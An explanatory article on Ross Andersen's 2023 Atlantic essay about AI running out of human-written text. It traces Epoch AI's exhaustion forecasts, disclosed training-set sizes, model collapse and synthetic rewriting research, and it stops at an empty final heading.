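# Ross Andersen's "What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?" and the forecast that AI will run out of human text

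## What the essay argued in January 2023

The American journalist Ross Andersen published the essay "What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?" in *The Atlantic* on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Andersen argued that the rapid progress of artificial intelligence might end early, because AI systems learn from good human prose, which is scarce. He relied on a forecast from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. A team there led by Pablo Villalobos had predicted that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text by 2027.

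### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Its core is a neural network, a layered set of mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. At first these values are arbitrary and the predictions are worthless. Developers then run the network over a huge body of text, a stage they call pretraining. The program handles text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A thousand tokens make roughly 800 English words.

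Pretraining repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token the human writer used and computes the loss, a measure of the network's error equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the text is "the sun sets in the" and the next word is "west", the loss is about 0.69 if the network gave "west" a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers, so developers can train on trillions of words. The method also requires text on that scale.

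Shady Characters' *1. Loomings* (2024) compares the finished model to autocomplete, while conceding that this simplifies a great deal. The comparison describes the mechanism fairly, but it can make the results sound less surprising than they are. To predict the next token in a chemistry paper, a court judgment and a sonnet, a network has to learn some chemistry, legal reasoning and metre, without anyone programming in each skill.

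Developers therefore expected more text to bring more ability. IBM's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, an interview with the journalist Karen Hao about OpenAI, describes the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, as the turning point. Transformers track relationships between words that are far apart, and developers can enlarge them efficiently. OpenAI's researchers concluded that a transformer with enough text and computation would not need hand-built rules of language or logic. Researchers had also fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. According to those formulas, a larger model needs more text to justify its size.

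The largest web collection used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, held 410 billion tokens, according to ISAW's *Research Recap*, in which New York University's Institute for the Study of the Ancient World estimates how much Latin ChatGPT "knows". That is about 330 billion words, or some five million times the length of Virgil's *Aeneid*.

### The argument

Andersen opens by jokingly comparing AI training to schooling. In the passage that beSpacific's *What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?* reproduces, AI is a "quick study" whose teachers lock it in a library for months, without sleep or bathroom breaks, until it finishes a speed course in human culture. The syllabus is "a decent fraction of all the surviving text that we have ever produced." Andersen's premise is that these systems owe their abilities to reading, his word for pretraining.

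He then turns to supply. He writes that good prose is among the most difficult things to produce in the known universe, and that for AI "not any old text will do", because models trained on books write much better than models trained on large batches of social-media posts. The rest of his argument depends on that comparison, since text in general is plentiful. The comparison is plausible, because a network pretrained on social-media posts learns to produce social-media posts. But it concerns only how well models write, and people want other things from them too. A clumsy forum post about a broken boiler may still teach a model something about boilers. Some buyers seem to share Andersen's regard for books. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books to escape their own AI slop*, described bulk sales of printed books from before 2022, though those buyers wanted the books because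 no machine had written them.

Andersen then turns to the forecast by Villalobos and his team, who compared the stock of high-quality text with the growth rate of training sets and projected that training sets would use up the stock by 2027. "High-quality" here means text that has passed some filter for usefulness, such as books, scientific papers, news articles, Wikipedia and selected web pages.

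In the excerpt reproduced in Ethical Psychology's *What Happens When AI Has Read Everything?* (2023), Andersen writes that ten trillion words would cover all of humanity's digitized books, all of its digitized scientific papers and much of the blogosphere. He writes that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, could read all of this, a task "well within its technical reach," but he does not claim that it will have done so.

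That guess was close, according to leaked figures on LifeArchitect's page *GPT-4* that OpenAI has not confirmed. They put the model's training data at about 13 trillion tokens, or a little over ten trillion words. But that total counts repeated passes over the same material, two for ordinary text and four for code, so the distinct material comes to at most 6.5 trillion tokens. If the leak is right, OpenAI had enough computing power to process Andersen's ten trillion words, but used part of it to go over a smaller collection again.

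Andersen next imagines GPT-4's successors absorbing the whole written record in their first few months, then taking "a two-hour reading vacation each January" to catch up on the previous year's books and papers. The two hours are rhetorical, but the image illustrates the essay's economic point. People accumulated the store of good prose over centuries and add to it slowly. A developer who has been multiplying the size of each training set can add that store only once. After that, the developer can add good prose only as fast as people write it.

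Andersen also considers the rest of the internet, where billions of people write every year and social-media platforms store the text. He judges that text scraped at random from the web generally makes poor training data, though Wikipedia is a notable exception. Web text will last longer than the good prose, but it is also finite. He cites Villalobos's view that within a few decades AIs will be powerful enough to take in hundreds of trillions of words, including everything people have so far put on the web.

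The essay forecasts that good prose will run out in about four years and all prose in a few decades. The gap between the two dates shows how much the forecast depends on Andersen's judgment of quality. If developers could train models as well on ordinary web pages as on books, the shortage would come decades later.

His conclusion is that if the supply of fresh text dries up, AI's "recent hot streak" could end early.

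### What Andersen reported and what he inferred

The dates in this argument come from Epoch AI, but the claim about progress is Andersen's own, and it does not follow from the dates alone. Running out of a certain kind of text would slow progress only if new text of that kind drives progress and nothing else, such as a better algorithm, a second pass over the same books, or machine-written text, can take its place. Andersen allows for these alternatives by saying only that a slowdown "could" happen.

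Andersen's essay also leaves out a condition of the forecast. In Prospect's *What happens when AI trains itself?* (2023), the American media scholar Ethan Zuckerman quotes the Epoch AI paper's forecast that the stock of high-quality text will run out before 2027 "if current trends continue." Andersen writes only that the researchers "predicted" that programs such as ChatGPT will run out. The omission matters to anyone judging the forecast later, because developers who expect a shortage have good reason to change those trends.

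According to the standfirst, the line that *The Atlantic* printed beneath the headline, the dream of an artificial mind "may never become a reality" if good prose runs short. That goes much further than the essay's text, in which the risk is that a hot streak ends early, which would leave room for another. Near the close, Andersen considers what people should feel if AI does someday surpass human cognition, so he had not ruled it out. Editors commonly write standfirsts, and it would be unfair to hold him to this one, but readers who met the argument through blogs often saw that sentence too.

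### The hedges, and the closing thought

Andersen qualifies his argument in several places. He writes that future algorithms may let AIs "wring sense from our aggregated tweets, Instagram captions, and Facebook statuses." That would make poor text useful and the 2027 forecast much less urgent.

He also allows that big data may eventually have diminishing returns. Its implications for AI progress are less clear. If each additional trillion words improves a model less than the last, running out of words would matter less than it seems to. But a developer whose only method is to add words would slow down even without a shortage.

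Andersen's most interesting hedge is a comparison with his 13-year-old son, who has taken in "orders of magnitude fewer words than ChatGPT" and yet, Andersen writes, understands what he reads with far more subtlety. He adds that if his son's mind can be said to run on algorithms, they are better than those of today's AIs. The passage appears in *When we calculate how many well-constructed sentences remain for AI to ingest* (Althouse, 2023), a blog post by the retired law professor Ann Althouse. Rough arithmetic supports the phrase "orders of magnitude". A child who heard or read 20,000 words a day for thirteen years would take in about 95 million words, and the web collection behind GPT-3 was more than three thousand times as large.

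This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. The boy is evidence that rich understanding does not require ten trillion words. If so, the amount of text in the world limits one way of building AI, not AI as such. Andersen could reply that everybody was building AI that way in January 2023, and that nobody had the boy's algorithms. Both points are fair, and together they make the essay's claim a conditional one, that progress slows if text runs out before someone learns to do more with less of it.

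The comparison also doesn't test learning algorithms alone. As Althouse observed, the boy has preferences, a place in the world, and a nervous system that feels fear and desire. He learned what "hot" means partly by touching things. A word count leaves out most of what he learned from, so some of his advantage may come from richer experience rather than a better method of learning.

Andersen ends by turning from the supply of text to AI's kinship with humans. If AIs surpass human cognition, he argues, people will have to console themselves with the fact that the machines are made in their image. "AIs are not aliens," he writes. "They are of us, and they are from here." He adds that they know humanity's oldest stories and use its names for the stars. Both this consolation and the worry about scarcity rest on the fact that these systems consist of what they have extracted from human writing.

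Scholars have since offered a more restrained version of this idea. According to the literary scholar Ted Underwood, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans characterize AI as a "cultural technology", one that transmits patterns of human behaviour as libraries and the printing press do. Their view supports Andersen's account of where the machines' abilities come from. It gives less support to the consolation of seeing AI as a relative, since libraries are also made of human writing and people don't see them that way.

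### Early responses

Althouse replied the day after publication. She doubted that "shoveling more and more text into it" was the way to improve AI. She got more from rereading the best things, and from stopping to think and write about them, than she would from reading faster. She granted that this might not apply to a computer, which would not get tired and peevish as she would. Her reply offers an intuition about human reading rather than evidence about machines, but rereading is a real alternative, and the leaked figures for GPT-4 suggest that OpenAI was already using a crude form of it. She also rejected the consolation, arguing that the machines are alien and that their knowing our stories "ought to make us wary." Zuckerman's Prospect essay followed in September 2023. It starts from the same Epoch AI forecast and adds other obstacles. Authors were suing AI companies over the use of their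 books, and American law allowed penalties of up to $150,000 for each infringement. Zuckerman also asked why ChatGPT could not write the missing text, and cited a British paper, "The Curse of Recursion", which warned that models trained on their own output degrade. (Ross Anderson, who co-wrote the paper, is a different person from the essayist.) He compared the problem to an aquifer, from which farmers can pump in decades water that took thousands of years to collect.

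The worry was still current in December 2024, when *Nature* ran a feature on it, *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024). By then part of the shortage came from website owners blocking the programs that gather text for AI companies, which a count of well-constructed sentences would not reveal. Jones reported a study by Longpre and his colleagues of the best and most heavily used web content in three large training collections. Website owners had blocked these programs from less than 3 per cent of that content's tokens in 2023, and from between 20 and 33 per cent a year later.

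## How the exhaustion date was calculated, and why it moved

The forecast that Andersen cited comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, October 2022), which estimated when a single training set would need the whole stock of good text. In July of that year, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist had already argued in "chinchilla's wild implications" that text would soon limit language models. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a short companion to the paper, cited the post as background.

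Chinchilla was a model from the AI laboratory DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues had studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They settled on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, an approach called compute-optimal training. Earlier developers had favoured larger models over more text. Epoch AI's table of training sets lists DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with slightly less computation, and performed better. At the new ratio, a much larger model would need much more text.

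### The growth of training sets

Villalobos and his team projected demand in two ways. First, they started with the largest training set, about 2 trillion words, and extended the historical trend, in which training sets for language models doubled every 15.8 months. But that trend had depended on an abnormally steep rise in computing power, and they thought extending it far would be misleading. So they also estimated how much computation developers would have in future years and calculated how much text a compute-optimal model would need.

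Training takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens needs *C* = 6*ND* FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, *N* equals *D*/20 and *C* = 0.3*D*². The amount of text needed grows as the square root of computation, so a developer with four times the computation needs twice the text.

### The stock of text

"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates the amount of high-quality text by scaling up from what could be counted. It assumes 10 to 30 million digital books of about 100,000 words each, and averages this with an estimate from publishing rates to get 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words. Up to 170 million scientific papers, at 6,000 words each, add another 0.6 to 1 trillion, and public computer code adds the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. Some of the inputs were weak, and the remark "I don't trust this estimate" appears beside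 one figure for books published each year.

Books, papers and code made up 30 to 50 per cent of the high-quality material in the training collections of the time, and the rest was selected web pages and similar text. Dividing the estimated amount of books, papers and code by those shares gave a total stock of 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year.

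The stock of all text was far harder to estimate. The team tried several methods, based on measures including the number of words people speak near a recording device, the output of Twitter and the size of search engines' indexes. The estimates ranged from 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. That is a thousandfold range, but a quantity that doubles every 15.8 months grows that much in ten doublings, or about 13 years. The team's median dates for using up this larger stock were 2032 on the historical trend and 2040 on the computation-based projection.

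### From the stock to a date

Going from 2 trillion words to 9 trillion takes 2.2 doublings. At 15.8 months each, that is about 34 months, or from October 2022 to August 2025. The same calculation gives the spring of 2024 for the low estimate of 4.6 trillion words and late 2026 for the high estimate of 17 trillion. Including the stock's own growth of 4.5 per cent a year delays the middle date by only about three months.

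The researchers' own medians were earlier than this simple sum. They gave 2024.5, or mid-2024, for the historical trend and 2024.1 for the computation-based projection, and did not explain the difference. The 90 per cent range for the historical trend ended in the autumn of 2025. They also wrote that exhaustion would "almost surely" come before 2027. Andersen's readers saw this date, the outer edge of the forecast. A reader of *The Atlantic* in January 2023 would have thought the shortage four years off, when the researchers' central estimate was about eighteen months. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) used the central date, citing the same work as predicting exhaustion "by the year 2024".

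Villalobos and colleagues did not present these dates as a prediction of what would happen to AI. In the companion post they called their assumptions "unrealistic", because they had assumed that current trends would continue with no major innovation in the use of data. They also polled some of their own staff, whose combined estimate was a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040.

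### The revision of June 2024

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised their forecast under the same title, *Will we run out of data?* They estimated the stock of human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Their 2022 estimate was equivalent to about 10 trillion tokens. The figure grew about thirtyfold in under two years because the team changed its mind about which text was usable and how many times it could be used.

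In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues had judged the quality of text largely by its source, counting books and papers as good and leaving out most of the web. Penedo and colleagues, who were building the training set for a model called Falcon, tested this assumption in 2023. They took raw pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and removed duplicates and junk. Models trained on the 5 trillion tokens they kept outperformed models trained on curated collections. Marion and colleagues found that a model did best when they discarded half of a web collection that had already been through ordinary filtering. From results like these, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of the web's text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They estimated that this multiplied the stock of high-quality text by five.

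These experiments are relevant to Andersen's claim that "not any old text will do". He was right that developers discard most of the text they collect, but a carefully chosen fraction of the web is larger than all digitized books combined and trains a model at least as well on the usual tests. Those tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning rather than prose style, which was the advantage Andersen saw in books, so the experiments don't refute his claim on that point.

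The other change concerned training on the same text more than once. Until 2023 most developers had trained large language models on each text only once, and some researchers advised against doing more. Muennighoff's team trained models on repeated text and fitted a scaling law to the results. The law estimates how much fresh text, used once, would produce as good a model as several passes over a smaller collection. They found that repetition could make up for losing as much as 75 per cent of the text, with four passes over the remaining quarter, but that further passes help less and less. The experiments implied that repetition could be worth at most 3 to 15 times a single pass. Villalobos's team lowered the top figure to 5, because reaching 15 would waste much computation, and in their summary they counted repetition as a factor of 2 to 5.

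The 300 trillion tokens are therefore an "effective" stock, which includes the benefit of training on the same text several times. Dividing by 2 to 5 to remove that benefit leaves 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. Muennighoff and colleagues also pointed out that most languages have several orders of magnitude less text available than English. Developers who wanted to train a model mainly on Icelandic or Yoruba had already run out of text before anyone made a forecast.

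The team also measured the web in a new way. They chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from a clean sample of web pages, searched Google to see how many pages contained each, and used the results to estimate the size of Google's index. The median estimate was 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in each input, gave 510 trillion before any filtering. This count includes every public page that Google indexes, whether or not its owner permits AI companies to collect it. The blocking that Jones described in *Nature* six months later would shrink the part that developers can lawfully or politely use.

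### Why thirty times the text bought only four years

At the growth rate in the 2022 paper, a thirtyfold increase in the stock would have postponed exhaustion by six and a half years. The median exhaustion date moved by only about four years, from 2024 to 2028, because the estimate of demand had also risen. The earlier trend line started in 1990 and implied growth of about 1.7 times a year. For the revision, the team used about 80 language models published from 2010 onward and found that training sets were growing 2.4 times a year. The largest sets in early 2024 typically had 10 trillion tokens, and at that rate they would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years.

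Because training datasets grow so fast, errors in the estimated stock of text change the date little, and new sources delay it only briefly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding private text, such as closed social-media posts and instant messages, could bring the unfiltered total to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that anyone would get even that much, since training on private messages would gravely violate privacy and rival companies hold the text.

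### Overtraining

The 2028 date also depends on how developers choose the size of their models. A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it, and a model with more parameters costs more to run. It can therefore be profitable to train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, which researchers call overtraining. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, which is about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. With the same computation, Meta could have trained a larger model that was slightly better but more expensive to run.

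To estimate how far developers might overtrain, the team built a simple model of a developer's profits, in which customers buy more when an AI model improves and less when its price rises. If customers care little about price, the most profitable choice is close to compute-optimal. If they care more about price and quality, it can be profitable to overtrain by a factor of 5, or even about 100.

Under the earlier formula, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of 100 without changing the amount of computation means training on ten times the text with a tenth of the parameters. A developer who overtrained by that factor could therefore use the whole stock of text with a hundredth of the roughly 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that a compute-optimal developer would need. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use all the text by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of 5, and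 by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100.

### What developers went on to use

Many developers have disclosed the size of their training sets, so both forecasts can be checked. Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (2026) collects these figures from developers' reports up to February 2026. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has since reported 48 trillion tokens for its model MiMo-V2.5, one of the larger totals of the year. ProPakistani covered the new model in late April in *Xiaomi Just Made Powerful AI Open* (2026). The last column of the table shows the size the largest training set would have reached if it had grown from 2 trillion words in October 2022 at the rate in the 2022 paper.

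| Model | Developer | Release | Disclosed tokens (trillions) | 2022 trend (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 | 9 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 | 14 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | April 2026 | 48 | 16 |

Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, a third more than the 9 trillion words of high-quality text that the team had estimated to exist. By that count the exhaustion date arrived in April 2024, within months of the medians in the 2022 paper. Yet text did not run out, and Meta had reached its total by taking more from the web, not by using every book and journal. A year later Alibaba reported more than twice as much text for Qwen3, well above the 17 trillion words at the top of the 2022 range. Machine-written text does not explain the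 Llama result, because Meta stated that it used none from other language models in pretraining Llama 3.1, the next version, which had 15.6 trillion tokens. Qwen3 is a less direct test because its text covers 119 languages and dialects, whereas the 2022 estimate was for English.

Demand grew faster than the historical trend in the 2022 paper. By April 2025, the largest disclosed training sets were about four times the size that the trend implied. The 2024 estimate of 2.4-fold annual growth was more accurate for a while. Applied to Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, it gives 36 trillion a year later, which is what Alibaba reported. Faster growth in demand would only have brought the shortage forward, so the main error in the 2022 forecast was its estimate of supply, which relied on too narrow a definition of usable text.

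Few of the disclosed totals measure distinct human writing. Tramel notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 30.5 trillion tokens by training an earlier model on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text. The data for Arcee's Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens, included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, written by models. Xiaomi's 48 trillion includes image and audio data. Epoch AI's table also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, which is far more than any of these, but OpenAI has not published a figure and the number appears to be inferred from the computation used.

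Overtraining has since gone further than the hundredfold case, at least for small models. Alibaba trained the smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the same 36 trillion tokens as its largest. That is 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 3,000 times the compute-optimal ratio. This took no extra text, because Alibaba had already assembled the collection for the whole family. For text to run out in 2025, developers would have had to overtrain their most expensive models a hundredfold on ever larger collections, and no disclosed figures come close to that.

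Epoch AI does not appear to have replaced its 2024 estimate of the stock. In a September 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI (2025) announced a report on AI in 2030 that built on the earlier work. In the report, it judged that developers could probably keep scaling up until then. Xiaomi's total is about a sixth of the effective stock estimated in 2024 and less than half of the lower bound. If the largest sets grow from there by 2.4 times a year, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in the middle of 2028, the team's median year. But the largest disclosed total rose by only a fifth between April 2025 and April 2026, and at that pace the date would be 2036. The pace at the leading American laboratories may be quite different, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these totals for their best models.

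## Whether text written by AI can replace text written by people

Developers already supplement human text with synthetic data, as Arcee did for Trinity Large. It is not obvious why this should help, because everything a model writes derives from the text it learned from. If a model trained on a library writes a thousand new books, they can contain nothing about the world that was not already in the library, apart from mistakes and lucky guesses.

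Checking AI-written text with a program adds information when the program throws out wrong sums or code that does not run. Developers use such checks mainly in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Nobody can check ordinary prose that way, and the best-known early experiments suggested that training on machine-written prose harms models.

### Model collapse

"The Curse of Recursion", the 2023 preprint that Zuckerman cited, appeared in *Nature* the following year as "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. They began with OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue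 each block for another 64 tokens, which gave them an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on that collection, had it produce another, and continued for nine generations.

Perplexity is a model's loss converted into a number of choices. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were picking among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the Wikipedia articles before the extra training and 34 after it. Models trained only on earlier models' output did 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

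When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of the original text, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. A million-word sample of the model's output will still miss the word about 37 per cent of the time. Neither the next model nor any later one can then learn it. Shumailov's team calls this loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original and has much less variety. The team also showed that repeated sampling eventually makes every item the same, even with no other source of error.

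Sampling alone removes words slowly, though. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the number of generations before a word vanishes grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. A word with a thousand occurrences would last about a hundred times as long as a word with ten. The quick damage in the OPT experiment therefore probably had other causes as well. One candidate is beam search, which the researchers used to generate text. It looks for the most probable continuation, so it drops unusual wording even when the model has learned it.

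In the same *Nature* paper, performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles. These models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a small share of human text prevents much of the decline.

### Keeping the human text

A developer who generates synthetic text has no reason to delete the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two policies directly. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one series of experiments the new stories replaced the old ones, and the error rose with each generation. In the other the researchers added the new stories to everything that came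 before, and the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tested whether models can preserve an original collection, whoever wrote it.)

The team also proved a version of this result for linear regression, in which a model fits a straight line to noisy data. Each model produces data, with fresh noise, to train the next. If new data replace old, the noise from each round adds up, and after *n* generations the error is *n* times the first generation's. If data accumulate, generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise is diluted by that fraction. Because the error is squared, that generation adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The total error is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first generation's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times.

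Gerstgrasser's team also considered a developer who discards the original data but generates a larger synthetic collection each time, as large as the accumulated one. The error then grows slowly but without limit. The table shows the error in each case as a multiple of the first generation's error.

| Generation | New data replace old | Synthetic data only, growing collection | Original kept, new data added |
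|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The bound may not hold for every kind of model. In the team's experiments with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Accumulation is relevant to the web, where machine-written pages now appear alongside human ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, includes an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Gerstgrasser's result suggests that this need not ruin future models, as long as developers keep their older collections. But it doesn't suggest that synthetic text can make up for a shortage of human text. In the linear model, synthetic data do limited harm but never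 reduce the error, as a substitute for human text would have to.

### Restating a document

The more promising approach is rewriting, in which a model restates a human document in another form, so that the facts come from the document and not from the model's memory. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a simple test of this approach. Moonshot's researchers trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It answered 23.76 per cent correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.39 per cent after ten passes over a single rewording, and 28.94 per cent after one pass over ten different rewordings.

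Variety explains only part of this. About 70 per cent of the improvement came from the first rewording, even though the model still saw the same words ten times. Perhaps the reworded text was clearer, or the model that reworded it added knowledge of its own. Moonshot checked each rewording against its source and reworded each of its large collections at most twice. It also warned that invented facts remained a problem and that using synthetic data for continued scaling was an open research question.

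How much rewriting is worthwhile depends partly on its cost. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, extended the usual scaling law to include it. Their formula predicts the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens, of which a share *R* are rewrites, starting from a stock of *T* human tokens:

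*L* = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *E*(*R*) + *F*(*R*, *D*, *T*)

The first two terms are the familiar ones, and they shrink as the model and its training set grow. *E*(*R*) is the loss that would remain however large both became. It depends on how closely the training mixture resembles the text researchers test the model on. One part of it rises as human text leaves the mixture and another falls as rewrites enter, so the best share of rewrites is usually somewhere between none and all. *F* is a penalty for repetition that stays at zero until the developer starts a second pass over the human text. Rewrites delay that point because they take up some of the training tokens.

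Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens usually takes 6*ND* FLOP. A rewriter with *N*ᵣ parameters uses 2*N*ᵣ FLOP for each token it reads and 2*N*ᵣ for each token it writes, so if a fraction *R* of the training tokens are rewrites, rewriting adds 4*N*ᵣ*RD*. If the rewriter is as large as the new model and every training token is a rewrite, total compute rises by two thirds. A small rewriter adds far less. The largest model in the study had 22 billion parameters and its rewriter had 1.7 billion, so with rewrites making up 32 per cent of the tokens, rewriting added less than 2 per cent.

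### Rewriting when human text is plentiful

Roberts's team first assumed an unlimited supply of educational web pages. An existing model, SmolLM2, rewrote the pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical explanations. The researchers fitted their formula to small training runs and used it to predict what share of rewrites would give the lowest loss on 16 sources of text in larger runs. The predicted share rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 per cent at 10²² FLOP, largely because the computation used for rewriting mattered less as the new model grew. They then trained four models at 10²² FLOP, with rewrites making up none, 32 per cent, half or all of the tokens. The 32 per cent model had the lowest loss, within 1.1 per cent of the prediction.

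That model also had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, after about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. So a rewriter's ability does not set a ceiling on what a model can learn from its rewrites. But the model trained on human text alone also beat the rewriter on six of those ten, including all the sources drawn from Wikipedia. With rewrites, the model beat it on only four more, each by less than 1 per cent, and the rewriter still had a slightly lower average loss across all 16.

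The largest gains came where the rewriting model, SmolLM2, had knowledge that the web pages lacked. It had been trained on specialized collections of mathematics and code, and for those subjects the best share of rewrites rose to 100 per cent. Much of that benefit probably comes from passing knowledge from one model to another. Developers can gain from this only if they have access to a model with more knowledge than their own, so it cannot help the developer of the most knowledgeable model.

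### Rewriting when human text is scarce

A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues comes closer to the shortage that Andersen feared. They used only 5 billion tokens of human text to train models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on the same text. They then taught the rewriter to follow instructions, using 1,000 documents that GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, had rewritten. Those documents totaled 7 million tokens, so the rewriter learned very little from outside the original collection.

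Models trained on the human text alone began to get worse after three passes. At every model size, the best mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best result from repetition. The best share of rewrites also grew with the computing budget. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 13 per cent when the budget allowed three passes over the human text to 71 per cent when it allowed 24. At the smaller budgets, repetition remained slightly better for answering questions.

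This largely resolves the puzzle about the library. The rewrites contained almost no new information about the world, but the network had not learned everything in the original documents, and it learned more from the same material in another form.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, extended the idea with SynPro, a system that rephrases each document and also recasts it in forms such as questions and answers. In one example, a sentence mentions that the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, began in the American military in the 1950s. SynPro turns it into a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer. A network trained on the original sentence learns to continue it, while training on the question and answer gives it practice in recalling the fact when asked.

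Yu and Xiong trained the rewriting models by reinforcement learning, rewarding rewrites that were clear, faithful to the source and focused on material the new model had not yet learned. Whenever the new model stopped improving, they updated the rewriters and added another batch of rewrites. In the main tests, they gave each model a tenth of the human text that compute-optimal training would require. The table shows average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. The last column shows a model trained on as many tokens as in the SynPro run, all of them fresh human text.

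| Parameters | Human tokens available (billions) | Repetition (%) | SynPro (%) | Fresh human text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 4 | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

By the researchers' measure, SynPro made the human text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition did. At the two larger sizes it also outperformed fresh human text, though Yu and Xiong caution that the comparison is not like for like. SynPro's lead came from tests such as CommonsenseQA, which consists of short questions. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, fresh human text did better at all three sizes. Some of SynPro's advantage may therefore come from practice at answering questions. The rewriters were also built from an existing model trained on far more text than the small collections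 in the experiment.

In the 400-million-parameter test, SynPro closed 79 per cent of the gap between training on repeated text and training on fresh human text when it rewarded rewrites for faithfulness to their sources, but only 39 per cent without that reward. Before training with the reward, just 35 per cent of the rewritten documents were faithful. When the researchers discarded each old batch of rewrites instead of accumulating them, SynPro closed 57 per cent of the gap, which fits Gerstgrasser's advice to keep everything. Even the full system produced text somewhat less varied than human writing, a mild form of the narrowing that Shumailov's team had described.

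### Where the findings conflict

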